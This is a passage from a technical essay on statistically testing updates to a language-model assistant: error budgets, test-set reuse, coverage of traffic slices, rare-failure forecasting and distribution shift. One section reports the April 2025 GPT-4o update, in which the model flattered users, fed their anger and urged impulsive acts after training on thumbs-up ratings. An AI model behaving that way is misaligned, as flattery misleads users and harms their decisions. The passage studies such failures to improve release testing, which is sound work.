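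A fixed reference becomes less useful as the model improves. Suppose a year of updates has cut the assistant's medical errors from 8% to 3%. A candidate with 9% would still pass against the original, as bad candidates did under Baseline. The comparison with the incumbent would stop that candidate, but not a slow return to 9% over six updates. The provider can prevent this by replacing the reference whenever a version has proved better than it, which is how BABR chooses what it calls benchmarks. Replacing it after every non-inferior update would bring back bio-creep.

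Correct answers also change. After a new statute takes effect, the original model gets many legal questions wrong, so a candidate that is just as out of date easily passes a comparison with it. An absolute limit, checked on current questions, doesn't have this weakness.

The comparison with the original also requires more grading over time. Balachandran's method saves grading because an incumbent and its candidate agree on most answers. Suppose the candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 3% of questions but with the original on 30%. If the number of graded answers needed grows in proportion to the disagreement rate, as Balachandran measured, the comparison with the original needs about ten times as many. By the simple formula, it needs a hundred times as many.

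### Approving updates while the inputs change

BAC's guarantee assumes that the population stays the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon also simulated candidates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, as a model might during flu season. BAC approved some of them at the wrong moment and ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model without updates. Over the whole run the gap was smaller, with 68.7% for BAC and 71.2% for the original.

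Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, proposes a method for such conditions. It runs several approval policies side by side, from very cautious to blind, and after each round gives more weight to those whose choices have had lower losses. It then combines the predictions of the models they approve. It can also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost $\delta$, and one of the policies always declines. With suitable settings, the expected average loss over the whole period stays below

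$$\delta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the provider chooses. If declining costs 0.04 and the margin is 0.01, the average error rate is at most 5%.

The guarantee requires the provider to have a fresh random sample of correctly labelled cases in every round. The provider must also know a limit on how much any candidate's risk can change between recent rounds and the next one. Finally, it must assign a loss to declining to answer, and the right value is far from obvious for a medical question.

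The bound applies to the average over time, so it permits bad weeks. For example, ten weeks at 10% and 42 weeks at 3.8% average just under 5%. A clinic that used the assistant only during those ten weeks would face the 10% rate.

Feng tested the method on ten years of intensive care records, with a model that predicted deaths in hospital. The original model's average loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the period. Approving every quarterly update without checking it would have given 0.075, and the method achieved about 0.08. Feng also tested the method on Yelp reviews, with a model that predicted the number of stars from the text. A model trained only on reviews from January 2008 was off by an average of 0.85 stars at first and 1.15 later. With monthly updates, repeated statistical tests gave the best results, and Feng's method did almost as well.

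The Yelp test is closer to an assistant's work because it uses language, but the models still output numbers. The method averages the predictions of several models, which isn't possible with written answers to a legal question. It also chooses at random which cases to decline, which would be strange behavior for an assistant.

### A budget for wrong passes

A provider can limit the total chance of a wrong pass by treating it as a budget and spending a little on each update. One schedule gives update number $t$ the level

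$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 t^2}.$$

Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, these levels add up to $\alpha$ even if the updates never end. The chance of at least one wrong pass can't exceed this sum, whether or not the tests are independent. With $\alpha = 5\%$, that chance stays below 5% for the life of the product.

The drawback is clearest for the strictest bet in the section on release tests, which needs 149 clean inputs in a row to show a rate below 2%. A clean input is one with no error or, if the test counts disagreements, one on which the two models agree.

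| Plan for weekly updates | Level at update 52 | Clean inputs at update 52 | Clean inputs over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every test | 5% | 149 | 7,748 |
| Equal shares of 5% for 52 tests | 0.096% | 344 | 17,888 |
| Shrinking shares of 5% | 0.0011% | 565 | about 24,500 |

Splitting the 5% error budget equally across 52 updates requires less testing over the year, but leaves nothing for update 53. The provider could start a new budget every January, as long as it tells customers that the 5% is an annual risk.

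Under the shrinking schedule, the number of inputs needed grows only with the logarithm of $t$. After ten years of weekly updates it is 793. A developer that released a version every five hours would reach update 1,752 by the end of the first year and need 913 clean inputs for it. A busy service can collect that many in minutes if the test only counts disagreements, but grading that many answers every five hours would be much harder.

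An ordinary non-inferiority test, which allows some errors, needs about four times as much data at update 52 as it would at the 5% significance level. If the provider tests several candidates in the same week, it has to divide that week's level among them.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at the FDA, apply alpha-recycling, which makes an error budget last longer by passing the significance level used for an approved update to later tests. This is sound because the guarantee only limits the chance of at least one wrong approval. If the approved update was good, its test caused no error, so its share of the budget is still available. If it was bad, a wrong approval has already happened, and any later ones don't affect the guarantee. A developer can therefore test each candidate at the full 5% until one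 fails.

None of these budgets limits bio-creep. The provider may have a 95% chance of making no wrong approvals all year while its model still loses a point every week.

### How a test set wears out

The budget calculations above assume new audit data for every update. Graded answers are expensive, so a provider will be tempted to reuse the same questions every week. But each result affects what the developer does next. If the candidate fails on questions about drug interactions, the developer adds training data on drug interactions, and the next candidate improves more on those test questions than on similar questions outside the test.

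Even a pass-or-fail result reveals some information about a test's answers. Suppose a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 200 random sets of answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and learns only which sets scored above half. About 100 sets will score above half. If the developer then answers each question by a majority vote of those 100 sets, the new answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any other.

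Feng, Pennello and colleagues describe this problem as a tree. The developer's next step depends on whether the last candidate passed, so each verdict doubles the number of possible paths. Over 52 tests, the developer could have submitted any of $2^{52} - 1$ candidates, about 4.5 quadrillion. The provider can treat them all as candidates in one search and divide its 5% error allowance among them.

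This is surprisingly feasible in the simplest case. To pass at that level, a model must handle 1,933 inputs without an error, 13 times as many as one test needs but far fewer than 52 fresh sets would require. However, a candidate with an error rate of only 0.1% would fail six times out of seven, because a single error is enough to fail, so a practical test set must be larger.

The calculation also assumes that the developer sees only the verdicts. If the developer also sees each score, rounded to a whole percentage point, the tree has up to 101 branches at every step and the requirement rises to about 11,800 clean inputs. If the developer sees which questions the candidate got wrong, the calculation is no longer useful. The people who grade the audit data should therefore be separate from those who train the model.

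Dividing the budget equally over the whole tree is wasteful, since successive versions of a model are similar and most branches are unlikely. Feng, Pennello and colleagues reduce some of this waste by recycling budget and taking the similarity into account. In one of their procedures, the developer specifies beforehand an update method that ignores the test results. The closer the actual candidates stay to those this method would have produced, the less the procedure has to correct for. In their experiments, the procedures kept wrong approvals under control and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

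### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and others, 2015) describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls a developer's access to a reserved dataset, the holdout. When the developer asks for a model's score, Thresholdout compares the model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget $B$. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out.

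The noise prevents any single test question from having much influence on the answers. Dwork and others measure the remaining influence by

$$\frac{2B}{\sigma n},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $n$ the number of questions in the holdout. A value near zero means that replacing one question would hardly change what the developer sees.

For a tolerance of one point, the noise can't be much more than 0.2 points. With a budget of 52 and 10,000 questions, the formula gives 5.2, so replacing one question could make some answers about 180 times as likely. To reduce the formula's result to 0.1, the provider would need 520,000 graded questions. More refined analyses need fewer, but Feng, Pennello and colleagues still describe the datasets required by the earlier methods as immense.

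Fine-tuning may also use up the budget quickly. A model that has nearly memorised its training examples scores far better on them than on the holdout, so the gap would exceed the threshold on almost every request.

No method of reusing a holdout keeps its questions current, either. A holdout collected last year can't measure performance on this year's subjects, and if an update lets the assistant read X-rays, written questions can't test that ability.

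### Judging updates with the labels at hand

BRIDGE, Sunaryono's method for developers without separate audit data, reduces the number of useless updates but doesn't cover a whole series of updates. It splits the data into thirds and uses each third to judge an update chosen on the other two, which Sunaryono calls cross-fitting. To estimate the gain cautiously, the program draws 20,000 random resamples of the combined results, calculates the gain in each, and takes the value that 95% of the gains exceed (the lower bootstrap bound). This bound must exceed a margin of half a point.

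On the 11 new datasets, where BRIDGE cut the share of false improvements from 19.1% to 1.1%, Sunaryono also tested each component separately. The bootstrap bound alone reduced the share to 7.0%, the half-point margin alone to 10.2%, and cross-fitting alone to 10.8%. The bound and the margin together reduced it to 2.7% without cross-fitting, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from the bound and the margin, which require stronger evidence of a gain.

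Requiring stronger evidence also means rejecting some good updates. Per 100 decisions, accepting any update with a higher validation score let through 59.5 updates that truly gained more than half a point, while BRIDGE let through 24.9. Reserving a third of the examples as an ordinary test set had a similarly low share of false improvements, 1.3%, but let through only 13.4 of these updates. BRIDGE therefore makes better use of scarce labels than a reserved test set does.

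Because BRIDGE requires each update to be an improvement, it has no tolerance for small declines that could add up, but wrongly accepted updates still can. It accepted about a quarter of the proposed updates, which would be 13 a year if one were proposed each week. If 1.1% of the accepted updates are false improvements, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in a year is about 13%. That chance could be higher if a developer reuses the same labelled examples every week, but Sunaryono didn't test this. The preprint lists a bound for a series of updates to one model as future work.

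After accepting an update, BRIDGE also chooses a version again using all three parts of the data, so it may deploy one it never judged. Sunaryono checked the deployed versions on separate data and found that false improvements were rare, as the 1.1% shows. But a provider with a performance bound would still have to test the final version to satisfy the fourth premise of the validation argument.

### Evidence from language models

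Feng and colleagues' simulations used simple classifiers and Sunaryono's trials used conventional ones, so neither shows how fast errors build up in a language model. The closest evidence is ZayxShawn's experiment, in which a program that reused the same 40 questions kept accumulating useless changes to a small language model's instructions. Reusing a test set too often would produce that result, but retraining the model's weights might give a different one.

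An update may also damage a language model in a way that doesn't show until the next one. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a preprint, compares adapters trained to solve maths problems. One was trained many times on the same solutions, and another saw each solution once. In two later stages of fine-tuning on other material, the first lost 36.2 and 73.1 points more than the second, although all the models learned the new material about equally well. Models trained on fresh solutions changed about as little early in the next stage as the one that had seen each solution once.

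If this holds for larger models, a candidate can pass a valid test one week, replace the incumbent, and then be badly damaged by the next week's training. Comparing the new candidate with a fixed reference would catch the loss before release, but the provider would have no version suitable for further training unless it had kept an older one.

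## How much of a general-purpose model's use a test can cover

Comparing a candidate with a fixed reference reveals a loss only if the test includes questions on which the loss shows. Nobody can test an assistant on everything people might ask it, so a provider needs to know how much its test covers. Coverage is the share of some list that a test reaches. For a general-purpose model, three lists matter:

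- the uses people make of it, such as checking a dose or drafting a contract
- the conditions that can combine in one request, such as its language, the length of the conversation and whether the patient is a child
- the kinds of failure, such as false statements, dangerous advice and flattery

A test that covers one list completely can still miss faults on the other two. A test with questions on every subject misses a fault that appears only in Spanish if all the questions are in English. A test in every language can still miss faults if the graders check only the facts, because an assistant could get every fact right and still encourage a patient to stop taking a medicine. There are also too many combinations of conditions to test them all. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

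### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on sessions with experts, and a live comparison with a small number of users. Results on the test sets generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured it either,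 although OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged it and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

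OpenAI had no measure of the behaviour, and a larger sample of test questions would probably not have helped, because the behaviour was common enough to show within two days. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year before. The live comparison was a weak safeguard, since a model trained partly on users' approval will tend to do well when users judge it.

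OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the live comparison looks good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and publish the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. The sycophancy tests mainly guard against a repeat of the same problem, so the experts' veto may be more useful, because experts can object to behaviour nobody has thought to measure. The veto also fits easily with a performance bound because, like an extra slice, it can only stop a release.

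### How many clean answers a limit requires

Once the provider has chosen what to measure, it can calculate the smallest test that supports a given limit. Suppose the limit is an error rate of $p$, and the provider grades $n$ questions drawn at random from the population named in the bound. A model with an error rate of $p$ or more gets through without an error with a probability of at most $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

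$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The test requires 59 error-free answers for an error-rate limit of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, or roughly $3/p$ for a limit of $p$. A single error fails the model, so a test this small suits only models whose error rates are far below the limit.

The formula assumes that each question is a separate random draw. Questions written by the provider's staff are not random draws, and ten questions from the same conversation count as fewer than ten separate ones. For tests with no failures, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious limits that allow for doubt about independence.

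After fine-tuning, the 299 earlier answers no longer count, because they came from the old weights and the formula does not account for how similar the new weights are to the old ones.

### Choosing slices

To make a separate claim about each slice of the assistant's traffic, the provider needs a separate sample from each. If it divides the traffic by three subjects, five languages, whether the user is a professional, and whether the conversation is long, it has 60 slices to sample.

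| Division | Slices | Clean answers, 5% limit | 1% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| Subject | 3 | 177 | 897 | 8,985 |
| Subject and language | 15 | 885 | 4,485 | 44,925 |
| All four | 60 | 3,540 | 17,940 | 179,700 |

Even 3,540 answers is a low estimate. A model with an error rate of 0.1% in every slice, one-fiftieth of the 5% limit, would complete all 60 tests without an error only 3% of the time. If the provider grades 93 answers per slice and allows one error in each, the same model passes all 60 tests 78% of the time, but the provider has to grade 5,580 answers. Finding enough requests for a small slice also takes work. If a slice makes up 0.5% of traffic, the provider has to sort through about 11,800 requests to collect 59.

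A provider can't test every slice it can think of, but it must test any slice the contract names. After those, the best candidates are probably slices where an error would do serious harm and slices the update is likely to disturb. In the leakage experiments, the incumbent model's uncertainty predicted fairly well which answers a medical or legal update would change, so a provider could use that uncertainty to decide where to test more heavily.

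Another option is to make the test harder than real use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, write a system's failure rate as a weighted sum over types of input,

$$\sum_i t_i q_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the share of type $i$ and $q_i$ its failure rate. A test that gives extra weight to the types with the highest failure rates will have a higher overall rate than real use. For example, the assistant's error rate is 5.6% on a test that is half medical and one-fifth programming, but 3.8% in use, where those shares are reversed. If it passes a limit on the harder test, it also meets that limit in use.

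This works only if the provider knows which types are hard, and fine-tuning can change which ones are. Suppose an update cuts medical errors from 8% to 1% but raises programming errors from 2% to 6%. The error rate on the "hard" test falls to 2.9%, while the rate in use rises to 4.4%. A provider that uses such a test should also grade a simple random sample of its traffic, which doesn't depend on guessing which types are hard.

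### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Advice that would kill a patient should be far rarer than one answer in a thousand. Testing 30,000 answers and finding no such advice supports a limit of one in 10,000. At that limit, an assistant that handles a million questions a day could still give fatal advice up to 100 times a day. To claim less than one such answer a day on average, the provider would need about three million test answers from each version, none of them containing fatal advice.

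A Bayesian calculation shows how little a clean record promises. Suppose the provider starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $n$ clean answers, the probability that the next $m$ are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}.$$

After 2,995 answers without a failure, the chance that the next 2,996 will also be free of failures is one half. The chance of no failures in a day with a million questions is 0.3%. A provider with good reasons to expect a low failure rate could start from a more favourable assumption, but its confidence would then rest mostly on those reasons rather than on the test.

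Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as aircraft controls, which might be allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. One copy of such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and a single failure would give a very poor estimate of the failure rate. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

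Butler and Finelli found one exception. A system that receives one input a month and can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing. An assistant has some of this advantage because a provider can run many copies at once and collect three million answers quickly. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and a grader who makes one mistake in a thousand can't confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

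They also considered whether a record of repairs could replace testing. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the required level, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. A record of fine-tuning is a worse basis for such a forecast because retraining can disturb answers that were already correct, whereas repairing a program usually leaves the rest of it unchanged.

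### What an earlier version's record is worth

It would be odd to completely ignore an assistant's record from a year of use, but the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to doing so. Salako and colleagues explain that the standard accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Under that rule, the record of last week's model is not evidence for this week's. Salako and colleagues consider the rule too strict because small changes rarely ruin a system, but they acknowledge that it is hard to quantify how much the old evidence should count.

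*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the most pessimistic conclusion that a few stated beliefs allow. In one example, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure probability could be as high as 11%, because the remaining doubt allows for a system that always fails. After ten tests without a failure, the worst case is 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is just above 0.1%. No number of further tests can bring it below 0.1%, because the assessor never claimed that the old system was better than that.

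They also warn against using beliefs about the old system as the starting point for the new one. This can be too optimistic even if the new system is certainly no worse, because a very bad system soon fails in testing, while an improved version of it might be just good enough to pass yet still fail later.

A better record for the old system can make the new one harder to approve. In Salako and colleagues' calculations, more clean operation of the old version at first reduced the number of clean tests the new version needed, but eventually increased it without limit. A near-perfect record shows that the old version was excellent, but doesn't rule out that the change ruined the system. If the assessor allows for that possibility, it comes to dominate the calculation.

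The 90% confidence is difficult to justify for fine-tuning. Salako and colleagues suggest basing such figures on how often similar changes have reduced reliability. That history isn't encouraging for language models, since the three medical models became less safe after fine-tuning.

A provider can avoid relying on such beliefs, at least where answers are short enough to compare. As in a release test, it grades the incumbent's answers to limit its failure rate, then compares the two versions to limit how much the candidate adds to that rate. Suppose the provider wants to limit severe failures to 0.1%. It grades 7,376 random answers from the incumbent and finds no severe failures, which supports a rate below 0.05% with a 2.5% error probability. It then gives both versions another 7,376 random questions and grades only the candidate's answers that differ from the incumbent's. If none of these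 is a severe failure, this supports a rate below 0.05% for the failures the candidate adds, with the same error probability. Together, the two results support the 0.1% limit.

If the update changes 10% of answers, comparing the candidate with the graded version takes about 740 grades, while testing it from scratch takes 2,995. Later candidates can be compared with the same graded version until they differ from it on more than about 40% of questions, at which point testing from scratch needs fewer grades.

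### Sampling what people ask

Evaluators usually address worries about coverage by drawing test questions from real traffic. Common uses then get more questions without anyone having to list them, and the formula for clean answers applies to actual use. The same formula can also be used to calculate which uses the sample is likely to contain. A use that makes up 0.1% of traffic has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 2,995 random requests. One request is enough to notice the use, but testing the model on it would take many more.

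Sampling traffic doesn't fill gaps in the list of failures, because the graders still decide what to look for. Last month's traffic, like a reused holdout, also contains no questions about abilities that an update has just added. The provider has to reserve some of the traffic as audit data before it trains on the rest.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Software testers often cover every pair of conditions instead of every full combination. Six tests are enough for ten yes-or-no conditions. In one test, all ten conditions are absent. Each condition is present in three of the other five tests, and no two conditions have the same three, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests from five. Any two of these choices share at least one test, and each includes a test that the other lacks. Every pair of conditions therefore occurs in all four ways: both present,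 both absent, and each without the other.

This replaces 1,024 combinations with six, but it relies on failures needing no more than two conditions. The six tests miss at least a quarter of the 960 possible settings of three conditions, so they could easily miss a fault that appears only when a parent asks in Spanish about a child's dose. In ordinary software, a tester can inspect the code to see which conditions interact, but a language model has no comparable list of branches. Its answers are also random, so a single good answer to a combination is weak evidence. To support a 5% limit on each combination, the provider needs 59 clean answers for each, or 354 in total.

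After fine-tuning, the provider can reuse the design but has to collect new answers, and may also need to add new conditions. When the relabelling update taught a model to choose option C, the order of the options mattered. Few testers would have included that in a list of conditions for news articles.

### Estimating what the sample missed

A provider can estimate how much of its traffic belongs to kinds of use that it has never seen. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

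$$\hat u = \frac{N_1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the size of the sample and $N_1$ the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once. To see why it works, take one request out of the sample and ask whether the others include its kind. They don't if, and only if, that kind appeared once. The share of such requests therefore estimates how often a new request would be of a new kind.

Suppose the provider sorts 2,000 requests by topic and finds 60 topics that occur only once. About 3% of future requests will then concern topics missing from the sample. Even if the assistant gets all of these wrong, the overall error rate is at most the rate on known topics plus three percentage points. To support a 5% limit without assuming anything about unseen topics, the provider would have to show an error rate of at most 2% on known topics, or somewhat lower to allow for error in the 3% estimate.

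The estimate depends on how finely the provider divides use into topics. If "medicine" is one topic, almost nothing counts as new, but if every drug is its own topic, a great deal does. The estimate is also useless for failures when the sample contains none, because no kind of failure appears once and the formula gives zero. The limit of roughly $3/n$ is the appropriate figure in that case.

Fine-tuning affects this estimate less than most evidence about a model, because the estimate describes users' requests, not the weights. It remains valid after an update until those requests change. Estimates about kinds of failure depend on the weights, so an update can make them invalid even if the requests stay the same.

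### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

When a test finds no harmful answers, the result doesn't show which answers were harmless only by luck. A model might refuse a dangerous request every time in a test and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for this by measuring each question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour.

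Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the value such that only one question in $n$ has a probability that high. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log Q(n)$ often falls by a roughly constant factor each time $n$ is multiplied by ten. They fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a small test and extrapolated to larger numbers of questions.

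Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.0001, or $10^{-4}$, probability of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.001, or $10^{-3}$. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same ratio with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will be −2.25 at 10,000 questions and about −1.69 at 100,000, where the riskiest question has a 2% chance of a harmful answer. The provider can therefore foresee a serious risk from a test that produced no harmful answers.

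To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely each request was to produce one specific harmful answer, then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities instead of only the highest.

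The average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were much closer than that, some of the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands. The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, it correctly predicted whether at least one request would succeed more than half the time. But it needed at least 100 answers to each request, which takes a lot of compute.

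A provider can use these forecasts as warnings, but not to show that a model meets a performance bound, because they come without an error probability. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the original test, mostly on artificial requests, and assumed that the requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model breaks that assumption. Searching directly for prompts that cause a failure may turn up prompts that no user would type, or miss a failure by searching among the wrong prompts.

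The elicitation probabilities apply to only one set of weights, so a provider has to measure them again after each update. When the behaviour is one specific piece of text, the model can calculate its probability in a single pass, without any grading. The provider could compare incumbent and candidate on the same requests and notice that the probability of a dangerous answer had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if neither version ever gave it in testing. But fine-tuning also changes how a model words its answers, so the probability of one fixed sentence can fall while the same dangerous advice becomes more likely in a different wording.

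## When deployment inputs differ from test inputs

All these limits and forecasts assume that inputs in deployment are like those in the test, the third premise of the validation argument. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts the assistant and shifts the mix of medical, legal and programming questions from 20/30/50 percent to 60/20/20 percent, further towards medicine than the nurses did. The model and its error rate in each subject stay the same.

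| Subject | Error rate | Share of test | Contribution | Share in use | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8% | 20% | 1.6 points | 60% | 4.8 points |
| Legal | 4% | 30% | 1.2 points | 20% | 0.8 points |
| Programming | 2% | 50% | 1.0 point | 20% | 0.4 points |
| All questions | | 100% | 3.8 points | 100% | 6.0 points |

The overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 6.0%, which exceeds the 5% limit. This is one of the easiest cases of distribution shift, because the provider knows the error rate in each subject and can count the questions. Usually it knows less and has to make assumptions about what changed and what stayed the same.

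### Three kinds of shift

Let $P$ be the distribution of inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$ in the test, and $Q$ their distribution in use.

- Covariate shift: $Q(X) \ne P(X)$, but $Q(Y\mid X) = P(Y\mid X)$. People ask different questions, but each question has the same correct answer as before.
- Label shift: $Q(Y) \ne P(Y)$, but $Q(X\mid Y) = P(X\mid Y)$. Some answers become more common, but the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before.
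- Concept shift: $Q(Y\mid X) \ne P(Y\mid X)$. The same question now has a different correct answer.

The hospitals' questions are a covariate shift. As an example of label shift, suppose the assistant sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine. During a flu epidemic the urgent share rises from 5% to 15%, but urgent messages read much as before. An ambiguous message that used to be urgent one time in ten is now urgent about 27% of the time, so the covariate-shift assumption fails. The useful quantity is the ratio of new to old label frequencies, which is 3 for urgent messages and about 0.9 for routine ones. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses this ratio to build estimates when nobody has labelled the new data.

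Label shift also affects AI graders, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. There the label is whether the assistant's answer is right. Suppose a grader flags 90% of wrong answers and, by mistake, 5% of right ones. When the assistant's error rate is 3.8%, the grader flags 8.2% of answers, and about 42% of the flagged answers are really wrong. At an error rate of 6.0% it flags 10.1%. A provider that still assumes that 42% of flagged answers are wrong, and that the grader misses as few errors among the rest as before, will estimate the error rate at 4.6% and declare a pass. The correct calculation uses only the grader's treatment of right and wrong answers, which hasn't changed:

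$$\frac{10.1\% - 5\%}{90\% - 5\%} = 6.0\%.$$

This works only if the grader is equally accurate on every subject. If it misses a larger share of medical errors than of other errors, a shift towards medical questions also raises its overall miss rate.

A changed law is the standard example of concept shift. Suppose tenants ask how much notice a landlord must give, and a new statute raises it from one month to two. The questions stay the same, but the assistant's reply and the provider's answer key are now both wrong. Rerunning the old test would give the assistant the same good score as last year and penalize a candidate model that had learned the new law.

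Whether this is concept shift depends partly on what counts as the input. If the assistant reads the current statute along with each question, as Meituan's model does with company policy, a question with the new statute attached is a different input with its own fixed answer, and the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The model can then look up the answer, but this doesn't help the provider reuse its old test, which contains no question with the new statute attached.

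### Separating the new model from the new inputs

If the error rate rises after an update, the provider needs to know whether to blame the model or the questions. Let $f$ be the incumbent and $g$ the candidate that replaced it. The total change splits into two parts:

$$R_Q(g) - R_P(f) = \underbrace{[R_Q(g) - R_Q(f)]}_{\text{new model}} + \underbrace{[R_Q(f) - R_P(f)]}_{\text{new inputs}}.$$

Take again the candidate that raised medical errors from 8% to 10% and cut programming errors from 2% to 1%.

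| | Old mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Candidate | 3.7% | 7.0% |

Of the 3.2-point rise in the error rate, 2.2 points come from the new inputs and 1.0 from the new model. To separate the two, the provider needs the old model's error rate on the new inputs. It can estimate this by running the old model alongside the new one, without showing users the old model's answers, and grading both models' answers to a sample of those inputs. When both models give the same answer, the provider only has to grade it once.

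On the old mix of questions, the update appears to improve the score by 0.1 points. A release test on last year's questions would therefore have passed it, even though it makes the service one point worse for this year's users. The results differ by 1.1 points because the update lowered performance in the subject that now makes up a larger share of the questions.

This split has two weaknesses. First, after the opening message of a conversation, users are replying to the new model's answers, so the old model has to continue conversations that would have gone differently with its own answers. The comparison is therefore most reliable on opening messages. Second, the update itself may have changed the inputs, because a model's answers affect what users ask next, but the formula still attributes the result to the inputs.

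Methods that reduce the grading needed often address only one of the two parts, the change in the model or the change in the questions. *OTROPE* (2026), a preprint, estimates a new language model's quality from graded answers by an older model and ungraded answers by the new one. Both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, so the method cannot estimate the effect of new questions.

### Reweighting old results

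Under covariate shift, the provider can reuse its graded answers by giving more weight to questions that have become more common. Let $L(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$, which stays the same because the correct answers do. Then

$$R_Q(f) = \sum_x Q(x)L(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)L(X)],$$

where $w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)$ is the importance weight. It is 3 for medical questions (60% divided by 20%), two thirds for legal ones and 0.4 for programming.

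Suppose the original test had 1,000 questions, and the assistant got 16 medical, 12 legal and 10 programming questions wrong. The weighted number of errors is

$$16 \times 3 + 12 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 10 \times 0.4 = 60,$$

or 6.0% of 1,000, without any new grading. The estimate is less precise than it looks, however, because most of it rests on 200 medical questions. A common rule divides the sample size by the average squared weight, here 2.01, so these 1,000 questions are worth about 500 from the new mix.

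The weights describe the questions, so they remain valid when the provider fine-tunes the model. The provider still has to grade the new version's answers to get new losses before applying the weights to them.

Weighting by subject is crude because it ignores differences within a subject. If nurses ask harder medical questions than the test contains, the weight of 3 is right, but the 8% error rate understates how often the model errs on their questions. A provider can instead base the weights on the text of each question. It trains a classifier to tell test questions from live ones, using equal numbers of both. If the classifier gives a test question a 75% chance of being live, that question gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

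### A bound from the largest ratio

A provider that doesn't trust its individual weights may still be confident of an upper limit on them. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no loss is negative, then

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)L(X)] \le W\,R_P(f).$$

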